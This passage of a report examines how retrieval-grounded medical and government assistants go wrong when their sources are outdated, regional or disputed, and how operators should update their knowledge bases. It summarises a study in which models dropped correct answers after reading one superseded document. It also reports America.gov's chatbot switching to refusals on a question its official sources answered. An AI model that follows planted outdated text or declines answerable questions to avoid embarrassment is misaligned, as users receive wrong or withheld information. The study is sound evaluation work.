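Where advice had changed, web search added 4.6 points. This was far more than it added on the core set, but less than a third of the 15.0 points that the revised monograph added. Bergamaschi and colleagues think that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return older pages alongside it. All seven models scored lower with the superseded edition than with no reference text.

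In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure (130–139 over 80–89) and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Under the old US guideline, a patient like him got medication only if his risk was at least 10%. A new guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5% and replaced the risk calculator. His risk is 8.1% on the old calculator, which is also between the two thresholds, so whether he gets medication depends on the threshold and not on the calculator.

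The paper doesn't print the models' answers to this case, but it is easy to see what each condition gives them to work with:

| What the model has | Advice it contains | Answer if the model follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The old threshold, the new one or both | Depends on what it learned |
| Web search | Pages on either guideline | Depends on the top two results |
| The superseded monograph | Medication from 10% | Lifestyle changes only, which is now wrong |
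| The revised monograph | Medication from 7.5% | Medication and lifestyle changes, which is right |

The model could probably choose the right monograph from the titles, since the diagnosis is already known. An excerpt containing only the treatment tree might help further by putting the threshold next to the decision it governs.

Even a current web page could lead to a wrong answer if the model misses a detail. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) explains that patients with a risk below 7.5% should start medication if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail. A model that applied "lifestyle changes first" without the 7.5% threshold would give this man the old answer and cite the new guideline for it.

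This case also shows that the newest edition of a reference can be out of date. The guideline came out on 14 August 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025), yet the superseded edition in this case was the December 2025 copy of BMJ Best Practice. An assistant that used the newest monograph available that December would therefore have repeated advice that the American societies had replaced at least three and a half months earlier. A web search could have found the new guideline, but a test that used the December edition as its answer key would have marked the up-to-date answer wrong.

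### Advice for another country

In the regional cases, unlike the changed ones, both editions are current. In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The US edition recommends a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their risk. The International edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering a statin when the risk is 10% or more. She should therefore start a statin if she lives in the United States, but would not routinely be offered one in Britain.

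In the simple model of a restricted assistant, validity therefore depends on who is asking, because the same passage is right for one patient and wrong for the other.

Answering from memory, the models scored 11.1 points lower on patients abroad than on American patients. They had each patient's location and often used local terms, such as 999 for the British emergency number, but still applied American criteria. This makes the mistake harder to spot, because an answer full of British terms looks as if it follows British guidance.

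Web search raised the score for patients abroad by 4.2 points and slightly lowered the score for American patients, which narrowed the gap to 6.5 points. With the matching edition, the gap was 5.4 points and both scores were much higher than with web search. Almost a quarter of the answers for patients abroad still fell short. The models had to find small differences in a long text, and they may have continued to default to American practice in some answers.

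Supplying the other country's edition sharply lowered scores for both countries. An operator serving several countries therefore can't assume that a respected foreign guideline will safely replace a missing local one. The study also provides little evidence about poorer countries, because both editions come from one publisher and mostly reflect wealthy health systems, where doctors can obtain the recommended tests and drugs.

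### When the text contradicts the model's memory

The fall below the memory score implies that some models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens, mostly with models from other companies. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each question without any supplied text. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short statement of the old advice in the prompt.

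Knowing the right answer gave models little protection against an outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly from memory, but got 74 of them wrong after reading one such document. Large open models did about as badly on medicine, with 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers and 85% of Qwen2.5 72B's turning wrong. Software questions were the least affected, with 17% to 35% of correct answers turning wrong across four open models. The larger open models were no more resistant overall than the smaller ones.

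When the six open models in a further test received the current advice instead, they corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes and changed none of their correct medical answers to wrong ones. The models follow supplied text very reliably, whether it is current or outdated.

Given an outdated document and no instruction to follow it, the smaller Llama and Qwen models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Google's prompts only called the monograph relevant, but some grounded products, such as GOV.UK Chat, give a stricter instruction. An operator who wants answers to stay faithful to the source has good reason to do this, but it removes much of the protection that the model's memory still gives against an outdated page.

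The experiment was harsher than normal use because each document was a single recommendation with a year attached, and the model received nothing else. A real monograph has more context, and a real search might also return a newer page. But the Google study used full monographs and found an effect in the same direction.

A date on the old guideline would have warned a patient reading the German chatbot's answer about JAK inhibitors, but it may do little for the model that writes the answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals by keeping the old text the same and changing only the date on which the model had to answer. The two large open models changed their answer when they should have in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the text also stated when the advice had stopped applying, they did so in 47 to 50. Two small models improved much less. An end date works much better, but somebody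 has to know that the advice has ended, and an operator who knows that can usually replace the text.

Models may also lack the knowledge to recognise an old edition. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on questions about past versions of guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current versions. A model that doesn't remember what the 2018 edition recommended is unlikely to recognise a passage from it. Recognition may not be enough, since Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes labelled a document as superseded or doubtful but still followed it.

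### Should the model ever overrule its source?

A developer could let the model weigh the supplied text against its memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that does this, starting from the operator's estimate of how often the text is right. The system reduces harm from unreliable sources in fields where the model answers well from memory. The paper recommends following the text when it is curated and trusted, or when the model can't answer well from memory. In housing law, for example, the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and weighing them against the text didn't help. The method also takes about a dozen model calls per question.

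A simple calculation supports that advice. Suppose a reference is right on 96% of questions and the model's memory on 83%, and their errors are independent. Only the text is right on 16.3% of questions (0.96 × 0.17), and only memory is right on 3.3% (0.04 × 0.83), so when exactly one of them is right, it is the text 83% of the time. Following the text is the better rule, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the text has expired, and a single accuracy estimate for the whole collection doesn't identify the expired passages.

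An old edition can be better than no reference if most of its advice still holds. On the core set, the correct monograph raised the average score by 9.5 points over memory. Suppose an old edition gives the same benefit where the advice is unchanged but, at worst, makes every answer wrong where it has changed, a loss of 70.9 points. It would then break even with memory when 9.5 / (9.5 + 70.9), or about 12%, of questions depend on changed advice. If the old edition only halves the score on those questions, the break-even share is about 21%. When the comparison is with Google's basic web search instead of memory, the worst-case share is about 10%.

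It is hard to say how quickly a neglected copy would become worse than no reference. At two to four cases per item, the 32,621 US cases suggest that the monographs contained about 11,000 items. If each of the 630 cases on changed advice represents one changed item, about 6% of the items changed in nine months. On the worst-case assumption, a copy that nobody updated would reach that point after about a year and a half. It could happen sooner if people ask more often about new treatments than about settled ones, as the Icelandic service's users did about a new referendum. Some patients would get worse advice from the first change onwards, even while the old edition was still better than no reference on average.

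## When the official source is changed or disputed

In Google's tests, the newer edition of a monograph was always correct for the changed cases. It is harder to tell which version is correct when a publisher changes its advice and other experts think the old advice was better. This happened in the United States with the vaccine guidance of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. An assistant limited to CDC pages would have changed its answer about a vaccine for newborns in December 2025 and changed it back three months later.

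### How the federal advice changed and changed back

*What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) explains that the CDC's schedule of recommended childhood vaccines influences what insurers cover and which vaccines states require for school. The CDC normally sets the schedule after hearing from a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members of the panel and chose new ones.

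One of the disputed vaccines protects against hepatitis B, a liver virus that can pass from mother to baby at birth.

| Date | What happened | Federal advice on a birth dose if the mother tests negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | The CDC's schedule before the changes | Routine for every baby |
| 16 December 2025 | The CDC adopts a vote by Kennedy's panel | Parents decide with a doctor |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the schedule without consulting the panel | Parents decide with a doctor |
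| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge blocks both changes | Routine for every baby |
| 10 August 2026 | President Trump signs an order supporting the cuts | Schedule unchanged |

Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), justified the January cut with an assessment of other wealthy countries' schedules, public trust and vaccine safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. The August order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), repeats the assessment's main findings that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education, without mandates.

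The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, replies that no new evidence justifies significant changes. In January it published its own schedule, breaking with the CDC for the first time in 30 years. At least 28 state health departments said they would follow the Academy's schedule, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* in Becker's Hospital Review.

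The two arguments are about somewhat different questions. Other countries' shorter schedules don't show that American children would do as well with fewer vaccines, because countries differ in how common the diseases are and how reliably they test pregnant women. A lack of new evidence doesn't prove that the old schedule was ideal either, but it is a good reason not to change it suddenly.

The judge found that Kennedy had probably broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels, and that the CDC could not make the January cut without consulting ACIP. He could reach both findings without deciding who was right about the medicine. The American College of Physicians, one of several medical groups that welcomed the order, describes it as preliminary in *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). The CDC then restored its July 2025 schedule, including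 the routine birth dose (MHA's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*).

The government appealed only against the block on 13 of Kennedy's appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the appeals judges doubted that part of the order at a hearing on 6 October. The panel had not met since March. If the government wins, Kennedy could refill the panel and it could vote on hepatitis B again, so the restored advice may not last.

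The August order lists hepatitis B among the vaccines for high-risk groups or for parents to decide on with a doctor. Dorit Reiss, a law professor whom Mosbergen interviewed, says the order cannot legally change the schedule. But it means that two parts of the federal government have published different advice.

### One question put to three assistants

Suppose a pregnant woman has tested negative for hepatitis B and asks whether her baby should have the vaccine at birth. The table shows hypothetical answers from three assistants, each following an up-to-date copy of its source. The Academy still recommends the hepatitis B vaccine, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The table assumes that the Academy kept the first dose at birth when it broke with the CDC.

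| When she asks | CDC pages only | Academy's schedule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Both recommend it |
| February 2026 | Decide with your doctor | Yes | They disagree |
| October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Both recommend it |

An assistant that used only CDC pages would have given a different answer for 90 days. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so nearly 900,000 were born in that time. A parent who asked the assistant in February would not have learned that the Academy and more than half of the states disagreed with the CDC.

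The February advice was also easy to misstate. HHS's *CDC Adopts Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Immunization for Infants* (2025) applies only to babies whose mothers test negative, and it suggests giving the first dose no earlier than two months of age if the baby doesn't get one at birth. Summarizing this as "The CDC no longer recommends the vaccine at birth" would have been inaccurate, and dangerous for the baby of an infected mother.

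An assistant that used only the Academy's schedule would have given the same answer throughout. But it would not have told parents in February that federal advice had changed, which could matter for insurance or for a clinic that follows the CDC. The practical harm was probably small, because HHS said that insurers would keep covering the vaccines it had moved out of the routine schedule. The assistant also would not have mentioned that the Academy was suing Kennedy over the federal schedule, which some readers would want to know even though the lawsuit doesn't make the Academy's advice wrong.

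In February, showing both sources side by side would have been the most informative of the three options, but it would have left the choice to a parent with very little time. New York's guidance, as Hep Free NYC (2026) summarises it, calls for the dose within 24 hours of birth.

By October the two sources agree, but the CDC's advice rests on a preliminary court order, and the president has called for something else. The same display makes the matter look settled because it compares only the recommendations. The assistant also needs to note the legal status of each one.

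A wider search might not supply that note. *NYS joins lawsuit seeking return of federal schedule for 7 childhood vaccines* (Asbury, 2026) describes the January cut and a lawsuit by 16 states to reverse it, but doesn't mention that a judge had already blocked the cut. An assistant that retrieved only this article would probably tell the parent that the cut was in force. A search of federal websites has a similar problem, because it could return the restored schedule, the December announcement and the August order, which are all official.

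Sources measure the January cut differently. Mosbergen and Asbury count a drop from 17 routine vaccines to 11, while Becker's Hospital Review reports a drop from 18 diseases to 11. The states' lawsuit concerns seven vaccines, including one against meningitis that is missing from Mosbergen's list of six. An assistant that retrieved all of these might report that the sources disagree about the facts when the writers are only counting differently.

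The dispute also undermines guideline adherence as a measure of correctness. If a researcher had graded the Academy-only assistant against the CDC's current schedule, its answer on the birth dose would have been right in November, wrong in February and right again by April, even though the answer stayed the same. The simple model of a restricted assistant uses a single number for validity, but the two sides of this dispute would have given that number different values.

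### The page on vaccines and autism

The CDC also rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism in late 2025. In the old version, the CDC wrote that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to Good Morning America. In the new version, it wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim and that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

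The television station KVIA reports that the CDC made the change at Kennedy's direction and that HHS said it reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Doctors and scientists replied that researchers around the world had studied the question for more than 25 years and found no link. Raymond describes the March court order as dealing with the schedule and the panel, not with this page.

"Not ruled out" sounds like a stronger claim than it is, because no study can exclude an effect of every possible size. A very large study might show that any increase in risk is below a few per cent, but not that it is exactly zero. The phrase would therefore be true of almost any suspected harm. A model that shortens the page could easily turn it into "vaccines may cause autism".

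An assistant limited to CDC pages would get a perfect score for fidelity if it repeated the new wording. The model probably learned the scientific consensus in training, but that may not help much, because Ahmed and colleagues found that models often abandoned a correct answer when a document contradicted it. They tested advice that had been reversed, not advice in dispute, but the situation is much the same because the model is instructed to follow an official text that contradicts what it learned.

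Showing both sides works worse for autism than it did for hepatitis B. The birth dose involves some judgement about how to weigh a small risk, so two expert bodies might differ on it in good faith. On autism, nearly all of the research supports the same conclusion. If an assistant gave the CDC's sentence and the Academy's equal space, many readers would think that scientists are evenly split. To avoid that, the assistant would have to use the research as a source, as well as the two organisations' statements, and report what the studies found.

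### America.gov and the questions it stopped answering

At the CDC, officials changed the text that an assistant would read. The visible change to America.gov, the US government's chatbot, was in which questions it would answer.

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Its National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration runs it (Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The site's chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and draws on about 29,000 government websites. The site promises that every answer comes from official government websites, with links, and that third parties never influence the accuracy of the answers (Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). Like GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot is grounded in one government's pages, which many agencies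 write.

When reporters asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump wrongly claims to have won, the US government's new AI chatbot first answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. It still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data.

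According to Stan, the Associated Press reported that the site began declining "political questions" even earlier, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The change may have affected different questions at different times.

The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information". AFP reported on 1 October that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings to stop the chatbot contradicting the president. There are at least three possible explanations:

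- Someone saw the answers and added an instruction or filter to prevent more of them.
- The developers had always planned to exclude politics, and the filter was late or needed adjusting.
- The model's answers simply vary from one run to the next.

Chance alone seems unlikely, because two news agencies saw the same shift from answers to refusals, and the refusal is worded like a rule. It is harder to choose between the other two explanations. The timing suggests a reaction to embarrassing answers, but avoiding politics is also a common precaution in government chatbots. GOV.UK Chat checks its answers for political rhetoric, and America.gov's list of common questions rules out campaign and party information. The inflation answer is evidence against a general ban on contradicting Trump, though a hurried filter could easily have missed it. A dated public log of changes to the chatbot's instructions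 and filters would probably show which explanation is right.

Whatever the cause, nothing in the reports suggests that anyone altered the election records. The chatbot found an answer in official sources on Tuesday but declined to give one on Wednesday. An abstention normally means that the source has no answer, but here the official sources had one, so counting America.gov's abstentions would be a poor way to measure its coverage. A refusal is also harder to check than a wrong answer, because there is no cited page to read.

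The first day's answers do support one argument for official sources, which is that rewriting thousands of documents is much harder than adding a filter to one chatbot. The chatbot drew on records that many agencies had written over several years, under different administrations, and its answers contradicted the president who was launching it.

### Who should choose the authority

One defence of relying on an official source is that it is accountable, and the vaccine case gives this some support. Doctors' groups could take the CDC to court because federal law governs how it makes recommendations, and the judge blocked the January cut after 70 days. Nobody could have challenged an anonymous health website in the same way. But the ruling came too late for parents who had asked in the meantime, and it did not affect the autism page.

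An official source can also be legally relevant when its medical advice is in doubt. A parent who asks what a federal programme covers needs the federal schedule, even if the Academy disagrees with it. The state is the relevant authority for school requirements. Asbury reports that New York's legislature separated the state's vaccine guidance from the federal agencies' in May 2026, and that the state kept the older schedule. An assistant limited to CDC pages could therefore rely on an official source and still give a New York parent the wrong rules.

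Another defence is to freeze the source. An assistant that kept the schedule of July 2025 would have recommended the birth dose throughout and matched the CDC again by spring. The renewed match would have been partly luck, since the judge could have ruled the other way. The assistant would also have misreported the federal position for those 90 days. Most changes to medical guidance are very different from this one, and an operator who froze BMJ Best Practice, for example, would soon miss many useful revisions.

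An operator could instead accept a change only if the publisher followed its usual procedure. This rule would have excluded the January cut, which bypassed ACIP, but not the December change, because ACIP had voted for it. To reject the December change, the operator would have had to decide that the panel itself was no longer qualified. Operators rely on an official source largely to avoid making such judgements.

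Adding more authorities doesn't remove the choice either, because someone has to decide which ones to include and which to show first. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *What to Know About Changes to Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) told health communicators to treat the Academy's schedule as the most current and accurate until the courts decide. That choice is defensible, but people who distrust the Academy would object to it. Einarsson and colleagues were worried about this editorial power.

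It seems best to choose the authority by the type of question, as with drug approvals in the German rheumatology chatbots. Federal pages can answer what federal programmes cover, state pages can answer what schools require, and professional guidelines and research reviews can answer what is medically advisable. The assistant should also name the authority in the sentence itself. In October 2026, the parent could have read something like this:

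> The American Academy of Pediatrics and the CDC's schedule both recommend the first dose at birth. The CDC restored that schedule after a court order in March 2026. The president has since called for a narrower recommendation, but his order did not change the schedule.

Both sides could accept that as accurate. Someone would have to write the part about the court order and keep it current, because the schedule may not mention the order.

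A hospital could adopt this arrangement and publish its reasons. A federal chatbot's operator would find that harder because it answers to the administration that the Academy is suing. The difficulty is greatest when people ask America.gov about the president's claims, because the administration is the subject of the question and also controls the list of sources and the rules for refusing to answer.

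## Updating the knowledge base when a guideline changes

Most revisions to medical guidance are less dramatic than the vaccine changes and don't lead to lawsuits. The operator's job is to add the new advice to the assistant quickly and remove all of the old advice. In February 2026, for example, NICE published a revision that changed the first treatment for most adults with type 2 diabetes. An assistant using a copy of NICE's guidelines from 2025 would still recommend the old treatment.

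### What NICE changed

For adults with type 2 diabetes and no other relevant condition, NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015) now recommends offering two drugs from the start. One is modified-release metformin, which dissolves slowly. The other is an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a tablet that lowers blood sugar and protects the heart and kidneys. According to TM Magazine, the previous first treatment was standard-release metformin alone.

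The draft, which NICE announced in *Biggest shake-up in type 2 diabetes care in a decade announced* (2025), already moved SGLT-2 inhibitors from second choice to first. The full sequence took more than a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Lewis and colleagues download NICE's guidelines for their question-answering system |
| 20 August 2025 | NICE publishes the draft |
| 18 February 2026 | NICE publishes the final version |
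| March 2026 | Three local NHS bodies ask doctors not to apply it yet |
| 22 October 2026 | A diabetes charity reports that NICE has brought related drug decisions into line |

### From a new edition to a new answer

The NICE web page for NG28 shows when the guideline was last updated and has a History tab, so software can detect a revision by checking the update date every night. The guideline's number and publication date don't help, because NICE still lists the revised text as NG28, published on 2 December 2015. Software can also compare the text with the stored copy, which would catch a change that nobody announced. Lewis and colleagues obtained their 2,164 documents through NICE's data feed, in a format that marks headings and lists. Comparing text in that format is more reliable than comparing two PDFs.

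The software then pairs each recommendation in the old edition with its successor in the new one. It has to match the wording as well as the numbers, because adding a section shifts every later number. This is easier if the index stores each recommendation separately with its own identifier, as Issaoui and colleagues did with the concussion guideline.

NICE labels each recommendation with the year of its last evidence review and adds "amended 2026" if it changed the text without a new review. These labels record how NICE made a change, which is a poor guide to whether the change matters to a patient:

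| Change to NG28 | NICE's label or heading | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| An SGLT-2 inhibitor joins the first treatment | 2026 | Yes |
| A link to advice on eating disorders | 2026 | Hardly |
| Blood sugar targets refer to an "initial medication regimen" instead of a "single drug" | Amended 2026 | Yes, because most patients now start on two drugs |
| "Healthy living" replaces "lifestyle" | Amended 2026 | No |
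| A new recommendation for people who start an SGLT-2 inhibitor before 40 (August 2022) | "Minor changes since publication" | Yes |

NICE also changed its insulin advice in 2026 without reviewing the evidence, because manufacturers had withdrawn some products and others were in short supply. A filter that passed on only evidence-reviewed changes would miss this one, even though it matters to patients who can no longer get their usual insulin.

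Operators also need to check what an update deletes. In August 2019 NICE removed the advice on high blood pressure from NG28 because its hypertension guideline covered the subject. An assistant limited to NG28 would have lost those answers unless its operator added the hypertension guideline at the same time.

A language model can first sort the edits into real changes and rewording. It should mark doubtful cases as real changes, because an expert can dismiss a false alarm in a minute but may never see a real change filed as rewording.

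**Approval.** A named doctor or pharmacist then checks the list of changes to confirm that the comparison is right, that related recommendations still fit together and that the advice applies where the assistant's users work. In March 2026, for example, the NHS Derbyshire, Lincolnshire and Nottinghamshire ICBs' *Holding Statement* (2026) asked doctors in the English Midlands to pause local use of NICE's new recommendations while these boards, which plan and fund local care, checked the effects on staffing and budgets. An assistant in Nottingham could have reported NICE's advice accurately and still misled a doctor about local policy. The operator would have done best to release the new text with a note about the pause, since the old text was no longer NICE's advice.

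The evidence behind the change gives a rough estimate of the harm caused by waiting for approval. According to NICE, 123 in 1,000 people who did not take an SGLT-2 inhibitor had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death within three years, compared with 107 to 115 of those who did. If the benefit builds up evenly, a three-month delay means about one more such event per 1,000 patients. The number is probably lower for patients with no other conditions, because the trials included many people with heart disease. A few days of expert review therefore does little harm, and it could catch a missing precaution about ketoacidosis, a rare but dangerous side effect of these drugs. A safety alert may be too urgent for even a few days of review.

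Lewis and colleagues' software splits long sections into passages that overlap by 50 tokens, and it merges short sections together. Old advice can therefore remain in a passage that is mainly about something else. It is safest to rebuild all of a guideline's passages when the guideline changes, which is a small job because a NICE guideline in that system has only 34 passages on average.

The operator should build the new passages and their vectors in a separate copy of the index and switch to it all at once. GOV.UK Chat updates its index page by page as departments publish, which suits a site with many authors. If a single guideline were updated piecemeal, an answer given partway through could combine the new two-drug treatment with the old blood sugar target for people on a single drug.

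Some statements in a guideline can go out of date before the next edition. NG28, for example, lists the drugs in one class as of February 2026 and includes a price comparison from December 2025. NICE dated both, and the operator should keep those dates with the passages and schedule a review. An undated statement of this kind led to the German chatbot's error about JAK inhibitors.

When a guideline changes, the operator has to remove the old passages from the search index and delete any stored answers that relied on them. Many services store answers to common questions so that they don't have to generate them again. If the operator has logged which passages went into each answer, the software can delete only the affected answers. Otherwise it should delete every stored answer on the guideline's topic, such as diabetes.

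The old edition belongs in a separate archive, labelled with the dates when it applied. Someone reviewing a prescription from 2025 needs the advice that was in force then, but the assistant should never search that archive to answer an ordinary question.

After a guideline changes, some of the assistant's test questions should cover the changed advice. NG28 has separate sections on first treatment for seven groups of patients, including those with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty. Asking about each group twice, once for patients who can take metformin and once for those who can't, gives 14 questions. A few of them should have the same answer as before the update. NICE still allows metformin alone when frailty makes an SGLT-2 inhibitor unsuitable, although Diabetes on the Net describes the update as the "demise of metformin monotherapy". An assistant that no longer recommends metformin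 alone for anyone would be wrong for those patients.

Other questions should cover advice that did not change. If an assistant makes no errors on 300 such questions, its true error rate is probably below 1%. The answer key must also come from the new edition, or the test will mark correct answers wrong.

A conventional reference to "NICE, 2015" would make current advice look eleven years old and would not distinguish it from the advice it replaced. A better reference is "NICE guideline NG28, recommendation 1.13.1, updated 18 February 2026, checked 1 December 2026". The last date shows that someone has recently checked for a newer version.

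**Rolling back.** Suppose a doctor reports, the day after the release, that answers about SGLT-2 inhibitors omit the precautions against ketoacidosis. NICE gives the first treatment on page 32 and those precautions on page 70, so a search could easily find one without the other. Switching back to the old index would take seconds, but it would also restore the old advice to start with metformin alone. If the operator versions the text and the software separately, it can restore the earlier software and keep the new text. Until that is ready, the assistant can decline to answer questions about diabetes drugs and link to the guideline. Going back to the old text makes sense when the publisher has restored it, as the CDC did with its vaccine schedule.

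### If both editions stay searchable

A doctor asks what a 50-year-old with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and no other conditions should take first. If the operator has added the new edition without removing the old one, the search can find two passages that answer exactly this question. The model's answer depends on which of them reach the prompt:

- With only the new passage, it can recommend modified-release metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor, which is right.
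- With only the old passage, it will probably recommend standard-release metformin alone. The citation is genuine, so an automatic citation check will accept it.
- With both, it may choose either one or blend them. It could recommend modified-release metformin now and an SGLT-2 inhibitor later, which matches neither edition.

Ranking by similarity can't identify which passage is current, because both are about the same question. Ranking by date works only if the software stored the date of the last update, because both passages have the same publication date.

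Duplicate text also crowds out other advice. Much of NG28 stayed the same, so many passages now appear twice in nearly identical form. If the system always retrieves both copies, a prompt with room for ten passages holds only five different ones. An answer that needs eight recommendations would then be incomplete, even if none of them had changed.

Removing the old edition doesn't make all of NICE's guidance consistent. NICE also publishes technology appraisals, which determine whether the NHS has to fund particular drugs. In a consultation, NICE said the new NG28 was inconsistent with its appraisals of diabetes drugs. It proposed to update three appraisals of SGLT-2 inhibitors and withdraw four others. The Diabetes Research & Wellness Foundation's *Guidance for type 2 diabetes medicines updated by NICE* reported on 22 October that NICE had updated four appraisals and was withdrawing four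 others. NICE's documents had therefore been inconsistent for about eight months.

NICE's appraisal of tirzepatide, a diabetes drug that also causes weight loss, differed widely from the new NG28. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Tirzepatide for treating type 2 diabetes* summarises the appraisal as allowing the drug only if treatment with three other drugs has failed or is unsuitable, with further conditions on weight. The new NG28 lets doctors consider it much earlier for people who develop diabetes young. In May 2026, NICE stated on the appraisal's web page that it was still working on aligning the two. The appraisal document itself, NICE's *Tirzepatide for treating type 2 diabetes* (2023), was marked as last updated on 1 September 2025, so software that checked only that date could have missed the notice on the web page.

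An operator couldn't simply delete the older appraisals, because the NHS's duty to fund a drug depends on them. Lewis and colleagues avoided the conflict by indexing only guidelines, but their system has no appraisals to draw on for questions about funding. An assistant that includes both types of document should label each as concerning treatment or funding, and show NICE's notice while the two documents conflict.

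### How much of the knowledge base is out of date

A simple formula estimates how much outdated advice an operator's routine leaves in place. Let λ be the share of recommendations that change each year, T the interval between checks in years, and L the time from detecting a change to releasing it. A change can happen at any point between two checks, so it waits T/2 on average before the operator notices it and then L before users see it. The share of outdated recommendations at a typical moment is therefore about

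λ(T/2 + L)

If a fifth of the recommendations change each year, the operator checks every three months and a release takes 0.1 years (about five weeks), the share is 0.2 × (0.125 + 0.1) = 4.5%. Other routines give quite different results:

| Check for changes | Time to release | Outdated recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 5 weeks | 12% |
| Every three months | 5 weeks | 4.5% |
| Every three months | 1 week | 2.9% |
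| Every day | 5 weeks | 2.0% |
| Every day | 1 week | 0.4% |

Checking for guideline changes every day is the obvious first improvement, since software can do it at almost no cost. After that, nearly all the remaining delay comes from comparison, approval and testing.

λ varies by source. The comparison of two editions of BMJ Best Practice suggested that about 6% of its items changed in nine months, or 8% a year. At that rate, the 4.5% would fall to 1.8%. But an answer often combines several recommendations. If it combines eight recommendations, each with a 4.5% chance of being outdated, the chance that at least one is outdated is 31%, assuming the changes are independent.

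Publishers tend to change related advice together. NICE lists 13 dated changes to NG28 after its first publication. Five came in 2022, and the only two between August 2022 and February 2026 added or updated links. Much of the drug advice then changed on a single day that month. An operator on the three-month routine would have released the new edition between late March and late June 2026, depending on when its next check fell. Until then, nearly all of its assistant's answers about first treatment could have been wrong, even though the average share of wrong answers across the whole collection looked low.

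### The publisher's own delay

The formula covers only the time after the publisher changes its advice, so it leaves out the time the publisher takes to respond to new evidence, which can be much longer. In the diabetes case, 182 days passed between the draft and the final version, and NICE's committee must have worked on the evidence for some time before the draft.

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer timeline for a German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. The medical societies behind the guideline named the experts for its revision in February 2024 and published the new edition 20 months later, in October 2025. The previous edition was from 2021. If important evidence arrived evenly over the four years between editions, it waited about two years on average to enter the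 guideline.

The publisher's delay, D, can go into the same formula, which becomes λ(D + T/2 + L), with λ now meaning the rate at which evidence makes advice outdated. With λ at 0.2 and the three-month routine, NICE's six months from draft to final version would raise the outdated share from 4.5% to about 14%. A delay of 20 months would raise it to nearly a third. (The formula itself gives 38%, but it counts a recommendation twice if two changes are pending.)

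With a publisher that slow, an operator can do little to make the assistant's answers more correct. Moving from checks every three months and five-week releases to daily checks and one-week releases would shorten the total delay by only about 11%. The assistant would still follow the current guideline much more closely, which is the part the operator controls.

A draft guideline can give early notice of a change. From August 2025, an assistant could have told doctors that NICE was proposing to make SGLT-2 inhibitors a first choice. It would have needed to label this as a proposal, because the committee could still have changed the recommendation.

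### Living guidelines

Publishers can shorten D with a living guideline, whose recommendations they revise one by one as evidence appears. Knauer and colleagues say this is the preferred approach in a field that moves as fast as cancer treatment, but that it needs a lot of staff.

For the operator, a living guideline replaces an occasional large job with frequent small ones. If a guideline has 200 recommendations and a fifth of them change each year, the operator has 40 changes to handle, or nearly one a week. Each new version is easy to compare with the last because little else has changed. But an operator that still checks every three months will find about ten changes at once and lose much of the benefit of faster publication. It would make more sense for one expert to approve single changes within a few days, with the full set of tests running automatically each time, because calling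 a meeting and rerunning every test by hand for each change would be too slow.

Frequent changes also increase the risk that a publisher will update one recommendation but not a related one. When NICE changed the first treatment it recommends, it also had to amend its advice on blood sugar targets and on introducing and reviewing medicines. If a publisher released only the treatment change, the guideline's recommendations would conflict until the other changes followed. Operators can reduce this risk by recording which recommendations refer to each other and asking the expert to review the whole group when one changes.

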